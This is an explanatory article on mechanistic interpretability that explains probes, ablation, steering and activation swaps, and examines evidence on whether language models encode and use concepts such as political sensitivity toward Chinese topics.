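# Whether internal concept representations in language models determine their behaviour

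## How concepts are read and changed inside a language model

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. As it processes a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers. An observer can often use these numbers to tell what the prompt is about, for instance that a request is harmful or that a government censors the topic. The model's answer may or may not depend on that information. Whether it does is a question in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how the computations inside a network produce its behaviour.

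*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) opens with four language models answering a question in Chinese about Tiananmen Square, the centre of the protests that the Chinese army crushed in June 1989. One model repeats party propaganda, another gives the facts, a third makes things up, and the last talks around the question without openly declining to answer. Yet in all four, a simple classifier using only the model's internal numbers can tell politically sensitive questions from ordinary ones.

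The trace of the topic therefore cannot by itself explain the answer. In some of these models, the answer may not depend on the trace at all. Or it may depend on the trace in all four, but training has linked the trace to a different kind of reply in each. The model that invents its answer may also just lack the facts. Telling these possibilities apart requires a rough picture of what happens inside a model and of the few operations researchers use to read and alter it.

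### From text to vectors

A model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first looks up a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, for each token in the prompt. Its layers then update these vectors one after another. Researchers call the vector at a given layer and token position a hidden state, and use "activation" for anything the model computes on the way to its output. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) studies Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model with 26 layers and vectors of 2,304 numbers.

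The layers do not overwrite the vectors. They add to them:

h (after the layer) = h (before the layer) + attention output + MLP output

The running vector at each position is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes it as the channel through which a model's components exchange information. Each component only adds to this vector, so the hidden state at any layer equals the starting vector plus everything the components have added up to that point, ignoring some rescaling steps. An experimenter can therefore measure how much a single component contributed, or remove its contribution.

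Two kinds of component add to the vector at each position: attention heads and MLPs. Attention heads carry information between positions. A head compares the vector at one position with those at that and earlier positions, turns the matches into weights, and adds a weighted mix of what those vectors contain. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer) works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of numbers (the neurons), applies a nonlinear function to them, and projects the result back to the original size. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in another survey, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, that researchers often think of MLP layers as a memory, in which a pattern in the vector retrieves stored content.

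This division of labour explains why experimenters often look at the last token of a prompt. The final question mark in "What happened at Tiananmen Square?" starts from the same vocabulary entry as the question mark in any other question, so only attention can bring the topic to that position. The model also begins its answer from the last position. It compares its final vector there with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary, which gives every possible next token a score, or logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. It picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A refusal, meaning an answer that declines the request, therefore begins as a high probability on an opening such as "Unfortunately".

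Training sets the weights, the numbers that determine what each head and each MLP does. In pretraining, an automatic procedure adjusts them to make the model better at predicting the next token in a vast body of text. Nobody labels concepts during this process, but Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, start from the premise that prediction alone gives a model a wide range of them. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, offer a reason. The Golden Gate Bridge appears in text under its own name, as the orange bridge in San Francisco, and in hundreds of languages. A model that ties all these descriptions to one internal feature can predict what follows better than a model that treats each as new.

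In post-training, developers train the model further on examples of the answers they want and on ratings of answers. This produces an assistant that follows instructions, keeps to a certain tone and declines some requests. Frank attributes the difference between the four Tiananmen answers to post-training, and holds that it mostly leaves concepts and facts in place and changes how they affect the model's answers. Establishing this requires experiments on the models' internals, because four answers to one question are not enough evidence.

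### Reading a concept

A vector of 2,304 numbers is a point in 2,304-dimensional space, but two dimensions are enough to show every operation that matters. Suppose a hidden state is h = (3,4). A direction is a vector of length 1 along which researchers suppose some concept varies. In this example, v = (1,0) is the direction for "politically sensitive". The component of the concept in h is the dot product h·v = 3×1 + 4×0 = 3, which measures how far h extends along v. The other coordinate, 4, represents everything else about the prompt.

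The linear representation hypothesis is that concepts correspond to directions. Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Some concepts seem to lie along curved surfaces or to need nonlinear operations to read out. Even where a direction works, the model may also represent the concept elsewhere.

Models appear to represent far more concepts than they have dimensions, so the directions that represent those concepts cannot all be perpendicular. Researchers usually measure the overlap between two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they are opposite. Galeone and colleagues calculate from 1/√2304 that two unrelated directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude. Many concepts can therefore share the space with little interference, but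 changing one direction may still disturb another that overlaps it.

Researchers need labelled prompts to find a direction. One tool for this is the linear probe, a simple classifier. The experimenter runs the model on sensitive and ordinary questions, for example, records the hidden state h at some layer for each one, and fits a list of weights w and an offset b so that w·h + b is positive for the sensitive questions and negative for the rest. The probe sits outside the model and leaves it unchanged, so fitting one does not guarantee that any later layer computes the same sum or anything like it, a caution Zhang and colleagues express as "Decodability is not causality".

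A cruder tool needs no fitting at all. The difference-in-means direction is the mean activation on one class of prompts minus the mean activation on the other, rescaled to length 1:

d = mean of h over class A − mean of h over class B, and v = d / |d|

If the sensitive questions average (5,4) and the ordinary ones average (1,4), the difference is (4,0). Dividing this difference by its length gives v = (1,0), the direction used above. Galeone and colleagues take these averages at the last token of the prompt.

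A probe and the difference in means can give different directions. A probe can give extra weight to a coordinate that differs slightly but very reliably between the classes, whereas the difference in means uses only the two centres and ignores the spread around them. Both methods also pick up anything else that differs between the two sets of prompts, such as length, tone or how obscure the facts are, so the experimenter may end up with a direction for "long question about Asia" rather than the sensitive concept. The standard remedy is to use matched pairs, in which the two prompts are alike in form and difficulty but only one touches the sensitive concept. Frank, for example, pairs questions about Tiananmen Square with questions about Kent State University in Ohio, where National Guard troops shot student protesters in 1970.

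### Changing a concept

Reading a concept does not change the model's output, so researchers test whether the output depends on the concept by altering the hidden state while the model runs and observing what changes.

Ablation removes a direction's component from the activations:

h' = h − a(h·v)v

With h = (3,4), v = (1,0) and strength a = 1, the formula gives (3,4) − 3×(1,0) = (0,4), which removes the component along v and leaves the rest unchanged. With a = 2, it gives (3,4) − 6×(1,0) = (−3,4), which reverses the component instead of removing it. The vector keeps its original length but now points as far to the "not sensitive" side as it did to the "sensitive" side. In general, the formula multiplies the component along v by (1 − a), so only a = 1 removes it.

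Researchers also apply the word "ablation" to other strengths. Frank compared strengths from 2 to 20 on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B model. At a strength of 20, the toy vector becomes (−57,4), more than eleven times its original length. If a model's answers change after this, the cause might be the absence of the concept, the presence of its opposite, or damage that leaves the vector unlike any the later layers normally receive.

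Researchers also use "ablation" for disabling a component of the model, such as one attention head, by setting its output to zero or to its average value. The logic is the same as for ablating a direction.

Activation steering adds a multiple of a direction:

h' = h + a·v

Here a = 2 changes (3,4) to (5,4), and a negative a shifts it in the opposite direction. Steering at a = −3 gives (0,4), the same result as clean ablation, but only because the first component of this vector is 3. For a second hidden state, (1,4), steering at a = −3 gives (−2,4), while clean ablation gives (0,4).

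| Operation | (3,4) becomes | (1,4) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation, a = 1 | (0,4) | (0,4) |
| Ablation, a = 2 | (−3,4) | (−1,4) |
| Steering, a = 2 | (5,4) | (3,4) |
| Steering, a = −3 | (0,4) | (−2,4) |

Steering adds the same vector to every hidden state, so it can introduce a concept that the prompt never mentioned. Ablation subtracts an amount that depends on the state's component along v, so it doesn't change a state with no such component, and at strength 1 it can only remove a concept.

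The experimenter must also choose where to apply either operation. Later layers keep adding to the residual stream, so they may write the concept back after it is ablated at a single layer. Some experiments therefore repeat the ablation at many layers. Others intervene at only one layer to find out at what depth the concept still affects the model's behaviour.

An activation swap uses activations the model itself produced rather than newly constructed vectors. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts, say "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of", and saves the activations from the Colosseum run. The experimenter then runs the Eiffel Tower prompt again, replacing the activation at one chosen layer and position with the saved one. If the model now favours "Rome" over "Paris", the saved activation carried information about the city that later layers use.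 If the prediction doesn't change, that location may not matter, or another route through the network may have supplied the same information. Repeating the swap at different locations shows where the information is at each stage.

An experimenter can swap a whole hidden state between two runs of a model, or only its component along a direction thought to represent a concept. If that direction is v = (1,0), replacing the component of (3,4) with that of (−1,7) gives (−1,4), which takes the concept from the second run and everything else from the first. Swapping only the component tests a more precise claim, but it depends on the experimenter having found the right direction. Swapping the whole state doesn't require finding a direction, but it also transfers everything else in the vector, so a change in the answer may have little to do with the concept of interest.

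All three operations require access to the model's internals. Outside researchers can carry them out only on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights.

### Encoding, use and policy

With these tools, "the model has the concept" breaks up into three claims that call for different evidence.

A model *encodes* a concept if someone can read information about the concept from the model's internal activations. Probes test for encoding, which some papers call detection.

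A model *uses* an encoding if changing that encoding, and nothing else, changes the model's output. Ablation, steering and swaps can test this to the extent that they change nothing else. Use is relative to a particular output. For example, a direction might affect the tone of an answer but not whether the model refuses.

The *policy* is the learned, context-dependent mapping from an encoded concept to a kind of answer. For example, a model that encodes a question as politically sensitive may answer it plainly, refuse it, deflect it, or reframe it by engaging with it while favouring an approved narrative. Frank calls this mapping routing and infers it from the effects of interventions, but does not claim to have found a part of the network that contains it. The mapping can differ between two models that encode the same concept, and between English and Chinese versions of the same question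 within one model.

A hotel register offers an analogy. It shows that a famous singer is staying in room 12, so the hotel has encoded that fact, and anyone who opens the register can read it. A reporter phones to ask whether the singer is there. If changing the entry beforehand would change the receptionist's reply, then the receptionist uses the entry to answer. The register also lists the colour of the singer's car, just as legibly, but changing that would not affect anything the reporter hears. What the receptionist says about the singer also depends on the hotel's rule, which may be to confirm, decline to comment, or change the subject. Another hotel could keep an identical register and follow a different rule, and the same hotel may have one rule for reporters and another for the singer's mother. Reading the register would not reveal the rule. Finding it requires keeping the entry fixed,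 varying the callers and their questions, and recording the replies.

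## Showing that a model encodes a concept

Perfect probe accuracy does not prove that a model encodes a concept. Frank probed nine open-weight models, and in all of them, at every layer examined, a linear probe separated 24 questions on topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party from 24 control questions without error. The probes would very likely have done just as well if the labels had been assigned at random.

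### Why a perfect score can mean nothing

If three points do not all lie on one line, there are eight ways to colour each of them red or blue, and a straight line can separate the red points from the blue in every case. With four points, some colourings cannot be separated this way. For example, if the corners of a square are coloured alternately red and blue, no straight line has both reds on one side and both blues on the other.

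The same reasoning works in any number of dimensions. A linear probe computes w·h + b, so in d dimensions it has d weights and one offset to adjust, d + 1 numbers in all. Suppose the experimenter wants the result to be 1 for every sensitive prompt and −1 for every control. Each prompt then supplies one equation:

w·h + b = 1 (sensitive) or w·h + b = −1 (control)

A linear classifier in d dimensions can fit any labelling of up to d + 1 points in general position (for three points in a plane, this means not lying on one line). The classifier has d + 1 adjustable numbers and each point gives one equation, so the equations have a solution whichever labels the experimenter picks.

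Hidden states in Qwen3-8B have 4,096 dimensions, so the linear probe has 4,097 adjustable values and only 48 equations to satisfy. There are 2^48, or about 281 trillion, ways to label 48 prompts, and the probe can fit every one of them. Even with 8,194 prompts, twice the number of adjustable values, it can fit exactly half of all possible labellings.

Frank used a ridge classifier, which penalises large weights and so doesn't solve the equations exactly, but this made no practical difference. Across 200 random shuffles of the labels, the probe on Qwen3-8B still reached 100% on its training prompts at every probed layer from the third onward. Probes for food versus technology, science versus history and geography versus music, with eight prompts per topic, also scored 100% at all 12 layers.

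Shuffled labels correspond to nothing in the prompts, so a probe can score perfectly on them only because it is flexible enough to fit arbitrary labels. Food and technology do differ, and the model no doubt represents the difference, but a perfect score at telling them apart isn't evidence that developers trained a special food detector into the model. A perfect score for political topics is no better evidence of a special mechanism for politics.

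### Testing the probe on new topics

The usual remedy is to test the probe on prompts that weren't used to fit it. Frank first did this with six-fold stratified cross-validation, splitting the prompts into six groups with the same balance of sensitive and control prompts, then training on five groups and testing on the sixth until each group had been the test set once. The probe now scored about 50% with shuffled labels, which is chance, and between 73% and 100% with true labels across eight models.

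With mixed groups, however, the training prompts might include three questions about Tiananmen Square and the test prompts a fourth, which the probe could classify just by recognising the topic. Frank therefore also held out whole topics. The sensitive prompts fell into six categories: Tiananmen, Tibet, Xinjiang, Xi Jinping and the party, Hong Kong, and COVID. A probe trained on five of them and their controls had to classify the sixth, which it could do only by using something the categories have in common.

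| Model | Developer | Correct out of 48 | Weakest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Alibaba | 48 | none |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Alibaba | 48 | none |
| GLM-Z1-9B | Zhipu | 48 | none |
| Qwen3-8B | Alibaba | 47 | Xinjiang, 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alibaba | 47 | Tibet, 88% |
| Phi-4-mini | Microsoft | 47 | Tiananmen, 94% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | DeepSeek | 45 | Xinjiang, 75% |
| GLM-4-9B | Zhipu | 44 | Tiananmen, 81% |

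These scores range from 91.7% to 100% when each prompt counts equally. They range from 93.8% to 100% when each of the six categories, such as Hong Kong and Tiananmen, counts equally, with Phi-4-mini at 99%.

The stated design doesn't quite match the scores. Frank gives the test folds (the held-out groups) as 2 to 8 prompts. The largest is Tiananmen, with four sensitive questions and four controls. Those sizes add up to 24 prompts, not 48, and a fold of eight can't produce a score of 94% or 81%. Both scores fit a fold of 16, with 15 and 13 correct, so the real folds were probably twice the stated size, which is still small. The best and worst models in the table differ by only four prompts, and even 48 correct out of 48 is compatible with a true error rate of about 6%.

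The choice of layer is another weakness. Each score in the table is the highest that any of about 12 layers reached on the held-out test itself, so it is partly luck. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) gives an idea of how much luck can add. It tests probes for whether answers to medical questions are correct, using AUROC, a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With shuffled labels, the probes averaged 0.488 over all layers. When the best layer was picked for each of 16 combinations of model and writing style, still with shuffled labels, one combination reached 0.622.

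Luck of that size can't raise a probe's accuracy from 50% to 94%, so the held-out result is still valid, but luck could well change the order of the models. Frank also averaged the scores over a band of layers fixed beforehand, from 40% to 75% of the way through each model. For six of the eight models, this average was within 6 points of the best layer's score. For Phi-4-mini it was 83.3% instead of 99%, and for GLM-4 it was 78.8% instead of 94.8%. These two also did worst in the simpler test with mixed groups, scoring only about 20 points above shuffled labels. Those low scores are odd because mixed groups should be easier for a probe than whole new topics. The explanation may be that the scores come from different layers.

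### Politically sensitive, or just about China?

All six categories are about China as well as being politically sensitive, while the controls were about other places. A probe that detected only whether a question was about China would have classified every held-out category correctly. Leaving out Tibet doesn't prevent this, since the other five categories are also about China.

Frank concludes that the models encode a general concept of political sensitivity, but the scores can be explained equally well by the probe detecting particular names and phrases. In Qwen3-8B, the probe classified the held-out Tiananmen and COVID prompts perfectly by layer 3, while its accuracy on the Tibet prompts was 62.5% in layers 6 to 9 and 87.5% by layer 12. Frank suggests that some topics have more distinctive wording. If so, the high accuracy in early layers may be due more to that wording than to a general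 concept of political sensitivity.

The probe reaches 99% on Phi-4-mini, even though Microsoft, which developed the model, is an American company with no obvious reason to train it to follow Chinese censorship rules. This result doesn't show whether the probe detects China or the model represents which topics Beijing censors. The model could have learned the censored topics from newspapers and encyclopedias, which discuss Chinese censorship at length. In either case, a high probe score doesn't indicate that a developer trained the model to censor.

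The missing prompts are ordinary questions about China, such as how long the Yangtze is or how to fold dumplings. A probe for China would flag them, unlike a probe for sensitivity.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran a check of this kind on probes for harmful requests. They trained probes on seven models to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, and accuracy on unseen prompts from the same datasets was above 98%. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content with something innocent while keeping the grammar and length, so that a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. In the three models they tested this way, the probes recognised only 8% to 37% of the new prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o also rephrased the innocent prompts, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%.

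The probes had evidently learned the phrasing typical of lists of harmful requests. They also relied on alarming words, and wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of safe questions such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short word sequences, scored 84% to 100% on the original datasets without access to the model's activations.

The 98% figure measured how well the probes could recognise a style of prompt, because phrasing alone was enough to separate the training prompts. The models may still have a concept of harmfulness, and another probe might find it in the same hidden states.

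### Choosing the right control

The worry that a probe might learn a task by itself is older than chatbots. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the word vectors of an early language model called ELMo. For comparison they invented the control task. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, one of 45, and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. The tags have no meaning, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The gap between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

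selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0. A probe made from a small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The network's 97.3% is much weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes, because the network could also memorise most of the random tags.

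Layers can rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A probe on ELMo's first layer was more accurate than one on its second (97.2% to 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 to 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suspect that the first layer makes words easier to identify, and that this helps a probe memorise.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that their control task makes "love" always a noun or always a verb, whereas in English it can be either. The task therefore tests memory and bears little resemblance to language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.5% on random tags even though other tests had marked it as highly selective. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone, since the vectors may also help. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes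 measuring how short a message could transmit the labels with the help of the vectors. The message is longer if the probe has to memorise the labels.

Researchers still measure selectivity. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues did so at 19 points in the pretraining of two models to track how readable various concepts became. Barez and colleagues explain that when selectivity is low, the experimenter cannot tell whether the probe used the concept or something incidental. A low value therefore does not prove that the concept is absent.

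The original control method doesn't transfer directly to questions about Tiananmen, because it relies on words that recur in the training and test text, and each of the 48 political prompts is different. If each prompt gets a random label, the probe can't memorise anything that would help with a new prompt. The control score therefore drops to 50%, and selectivity adds no information beyond the held-out accuracy. To be informative, the control has to involve whatever the probe might be relying on instead of the concept.

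*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning will lead to the right answer in an activation swap. States from early in the reasoning lead to the right answer more often, so a probe could do well by picking up position alone. One control therefore gives every state at a given position the same random label. Another shuffles the true labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes tested beat this second control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they must have picked up more than position.

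The corresponding control for country, rather than position, would shuffle the "sensitive" and "ordinary" labels among the prompts about China. But all of Frank's prompts about China are labelled "sensitive", so the shuffle would change nothing, and selectivity would be zero whatever the model encodes. No reanalysis of those 48 prompts can separate China from sensitivity, so new prompts are needed.

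### Reading the model or reading the prompt

Even a probe that does track political sensitivity may show little about what the model has worked out, because a classifier with no access to the model can often detect the topic from the prompt alone. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore compares its probes with a classifier that uses only sequences of three to five characters from the text. If the two do equally well, the model still encodes the concept, but the probe's score is no evidence that the model has done more than retain information from its input.

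Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, used a second language model as the comparison. The experiment gave Llama-3.3-70B 100 requests whose framing conflicts mildly with commonly trained values, such as a message with an unkind premise. Llama asked a clarifying question in 42 cases and gave a substantive reply in 58. The experiment tested whether a probe could predict which response Llama would give from its hidden state at the last token of the prompt.

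With only 100 examples in 8,192 dimensions, high training accuracy would not have shown that the model encodes the concept. Jalal-Kamali therefore tested the probe only on prompts held out from training, chose its regularization strength without using those prompts, and repeated the whole procedure 200 times per layer with shuffled labels. Accuracy, adjusted for the uneven split between classes, was 63% at the start of the network and between 83% and 87% in layers 36 to 76. From layer 16 onward, it was higher than in all 200 shuffled runs.

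The same kind of probe, fitted to a much smaller Llama model with 1 billion parameters, reached 72%. The small model had not produced any of the replies, so its hidden states could help the probe only by reflecting the prompts, some of which are more ambiguous than others. The large model's probe scored 14 or 15 points higher. Jalal-Kamali acknowledges that part of this gap may come from the large model representing the same prompts in finer detail. That would be hard to rule out by comparing any large model with a small one.

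Tools that describe activations in ordinary language have the same problem, but it is easier to overlook. They feed one model's activations into a second model, the verbalizer, and ask it what the activations contain. *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two such methods on factual questions, such as what currency a country uses. With Llama 3.1 8B in both roles, the better method answered 64% correctly and the other 38%. The same model also scored 64% when given only the original text and the question, without the activations. With Mistral's Ministral-8B, the methods scored 61% and 27%, while the model scored 68% from the text and question alone.

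The researchers then trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations. Answers based on these imperfect reconstructions were nearly as good as those from the better method, so the descriptions may often just restate the prompt. In a further test, which required knowledge beyond the prompt, the descriptions often reflected knowledge stored in the verbalizer rather than in the first model. For example, if a verbalizer described a hidden state as "a question about a censored event", the first model may have supplied only the words "Tiananmen Square", and the verbalizer may have added the fact that China censors the subject.

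### Four levels of evidence

Frank proposes that anyone who claims a model encodes a concept should state which of four levels their evidence reaches:

1. Separability: a probe tells the two classes apart on its own training prompts. With far fewer prompts than dimensions, this is nearly automatic.
2. Held-out generalisation: a probe trained on some categories correctly classifies another. The model then encodes something that the categories share.
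3. Causal intervention: removing the probed direction changes the model's behaviour.
4. Failure analysis: the way the model goes wrong after the removal gives a clue to what the direction carried. After one such removal Qwen3-8B placed Pearl Harbor where Tiananmen belonged, which suggests that facts about the event had gone along with its sensitivity.

Frank also writes that most published probe studies stop at the first level. That seems too harsh. Hewitt and Liang scored their probes on separate text in 2019, and the work that Wang, Wei and colleagues criticise also used unseen prompts, although they came from the same datasets as the training prompts.

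The list doesn't require the experimenter to rule out a rival concept that is present in every category, which leaves a gap between the second level and the third. An intervention won't necessarily rule one out either. If the direction represents "about China", removing it might still change how a model answers a question about Tiananmen. That would also fit the Pearl Harbor answers, because a model without information about the country could easily name the wrong event.

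Passing the second level also doesn't make passing the third likely. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied models with separate pathways for understanding and generating images. Probes could read spatial information from the understanding pathway, but removing that information there did not selectively impair spatial reasoning.

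## Showing that a model uses what it encodes

A model uses an encoding if changing only that encoding changes the output. Experimenters can test whether the encoding is necessary for a behaviour by removing it from a prompt that has it and checking whether the behaviour disappears. They can test whether it is sufficient by inserting it into a prompt that lacks it and checking whether the behaviour appears.

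A model can use an encoding that passes only one of these tests. One model might store two copies of "politically sensitive" and deflect a question if either is active. Removing one copy changes nothing, but inserting one into a question about the weather makes the model deflect. Another model might deflect only sensitive questions in Chinese. Removing the encoding stops the deflection, but inserting it into an English question does nothing. An experimenter would miss that the first model uses the encoding by testing only removal, and would miss it in the second by testing only insertion into English questions.

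### Information, use and error

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) turns three conditions from the philosophy of cognitive science into tests for language models. On this account, activations represent a property, such as whether a word is a noun, if they carry information about it, the model uses that information to perform its task, and the activations can misrepresent the property.

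The condition on information requires the vector to encode the property, and a probe that succeeds on unseen inputs satisfies it. Use is harder to test, partly because nobody knows how the later layers extract the property from the vector. Harding therefore requires an intervention to make every plausible probe less certain, where a plausible probe is accurate, preferably linear, and no larger than necessary. Use is also harder to test because the same vector encodes other properties. For example, BERT, a 2018 Google model that predicts missing words from their context, could be given "The man with the children [MASK] at us". To predict "waves" rather than "wave", BERT may need both the number of each noun and the grammatical structure of the sentence. An intervention meant to erase only the number could also damage the structure, so a worse prediction would not show which loss caused it.

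The condition on error is meant to explain a model's failures. In Harding's example, BERT wrongly marks "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that the model has encoded "waltzes" as a verb. If changing that encoding to "noun" made BERT accept the sentence, that would be good evidence for the suspicion.

Philosophers disagree about whether the possibility of error belongs on the list of conditions. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) keeps it, and describes a small network that gives a wrong label because one of its circuits has marked two different inputs as the same. Either way, the possibility of error matters in practice. If a model refuses to explain how to kill a Python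 process, it may have encoded the request as harmful, or it may have encoded it as harmless and refused anyway. A developer would have to correct the encoding in the first case and the refusal policy in the second.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT uses the properties that probes can detect in it. They trained a linear probe to predict a grammatical property from BERT's last-layer vectors, removed the directions the probe relied on, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until a probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the altered vectors. For comparison, they also tested BERT after removing the same number of random directions.

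| Property removed | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word prediction before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76% | 11% | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 90% | 13% | 585 | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92% | 32% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 94% | 86% | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
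| Start of phrase | 85% | 59% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83% | 59% | 22 | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could identify the start of a phrase well, yet removing that information did not harm the model's performance. Removing coarse part of speech lowered performance by 32 points, far more than removing random directions did. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with the damage (about 0.09 in absolute value, where 1 is a perfect correlation). With only six properties, however, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so the phrase-start result is better evidence than the correlation. The result for grammatical relations shows little, because the procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random did almost as much damage.

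In this set-up, the input included the word BERT had to predict, so its accuracy started at 94%. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, accuracy started at about 58%, and removing information about phrase starts and ends lowered it by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively, slightly more than random removal did. Removing this information from the middle layers lowered accuracy more. BERT therefore seems to use phrase boundaries somewhat, but mostly before the last layer.

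When the word was hidden, removing coarse part-of-speech information from BERT affected some types of word much more than others. Accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences, BERT's predictions changed from "and", "of" and "a" to "rotate", "say" and "final". BERT needed the information mainly to predict where small grammatical words belonged, which a single average would not have shown.

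Elazar and colleagues checked whether they had removed too much by restoring the true labels and retraining the output step. With the word visible, accuracy rose to 97% for coarse part of speech, so the missing property could account for the drop in accuracy. For grammatical relations, accuracy recovered only to 74%.

They also found signs that they had removed too little. After they removed coarse part-of-speech information from any one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. Since the procedure removes everything a linear probe can use, *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) takes such recoveries as evidence that BERT also encodes some properties nonlinearly.

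Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both problems. An intervention is complete if it fully changes the target concept, and selective if it leaves other concepts alone. Every leading method they tested showed a tradeoff between completeness and selectivity. Methods that replaced a concept's value, for instance changing singular to plural, were more complete and more reliable overall than methods that erased the concept. The most reliable interventions also had the most consistent effects on the model's behaviour.

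Wang and colleagues later measured, over the course of pretraining, how sensitive a model's prediction error was to small changes along a concept's directions. Concepts usually became easier for probes to read as training went on, but this sensitivity often peaked early and then fell, and for some concepts it rose again. Sensitivity to small changes doesn't prove that the model uses a concept, but it evidently can't be inferred from probe accuracy.

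### When an experiment misses real use

An intervention can fail to change the output because the model has another copy of the concept. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) reports that question-answering models encode syntax redundantly. A standard probe can succeed by learning one copy, so an intervention based on it leaves the others intact. Training the probe with dropout, which hides random parts of the vector, forces it to draw on several copies. Interventions based on these probes showed that the models used syntax, which interventions based on standard probes had not shown.

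The copies may also lie in different layers. In Emu3, a model that works with both images and text, Zhang and colleagues found an early and a late group of layers where removing a direction hurt the same tasks to nearly the same degree (a correlation of 0.97), which suggests two copies of the spatial information. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites earlier evidence of backup components, which normally do nothing but can take over when an experimenter disables another part of the model. Swapping a single attention head may therefore have little effect even if the head normally matters.

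Removing a direction may also have no effect because the experimenter chose the wrong one. Zhang and colleagues looked for a direction separating text from images in ten models, and tested whether removing it impaired spatial reasoning about text. Removing their standard direction did so in nine. In Chameleon-30B it did not, but removing a direction computed from full sequences like those the model normally receives had a large effect. If they had tested only the standard direction, they would have concluded that this model didn't use the information.

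### When an effect misleads

An intervention that is too large can change the output without showing how the model normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) notes that some experiments multiply a feature's strength by up to 15. The later layers may then get a vector unlike those they normally receive. Frank's ablations of political sensitivity, at strengths of up to 20, may have the same problem.

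Even swapping part of one normal activation into another can produce an abnormal one. Suppose all normal activations lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1,0) and the second from (0,1) gives (1,1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre. Grant and colleagues found that three common kinds of intervention all shifted activations away from their natural distribution.

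Such a shift is harmless if it lies in directions that the later layers ignore, but harmful if it activates a pathway the model doesn't use on normal inputs. The harm also depends on the claim, because an experimenter who wants to explain an answer has to care how the intervention works, while one who only wants to control the answer may not.

Makelov and colleagues show how this can happen in a network with one input, three hidden units and one output. An input x gives the hidden state (x, 0, x), and the output is

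0 × (first unit) + 2 × (second unit) + 1 × (third unit) = x

An input of 1 sets the three units to (1,0,1) and gives an output of 1, and an input of 5 sets them to (5,0,5) and gives an output of 5. Copying only the third unit's value from the second run into the first gives (1,0,5), and the output becomes 5, as it should.

Swapping the component along v = (0.71, 0.71, 0), which points halfway between the first two units, changes the hidden state to (3,2,1) and the output to 2×2 + 1×1 = 5. The swap appears completely successful, although the first unit has no connection to the output and the second is 0 for every input. Because v mixes the two, the difference between the runs in the first unit changes the value of the second, which then affects the output.

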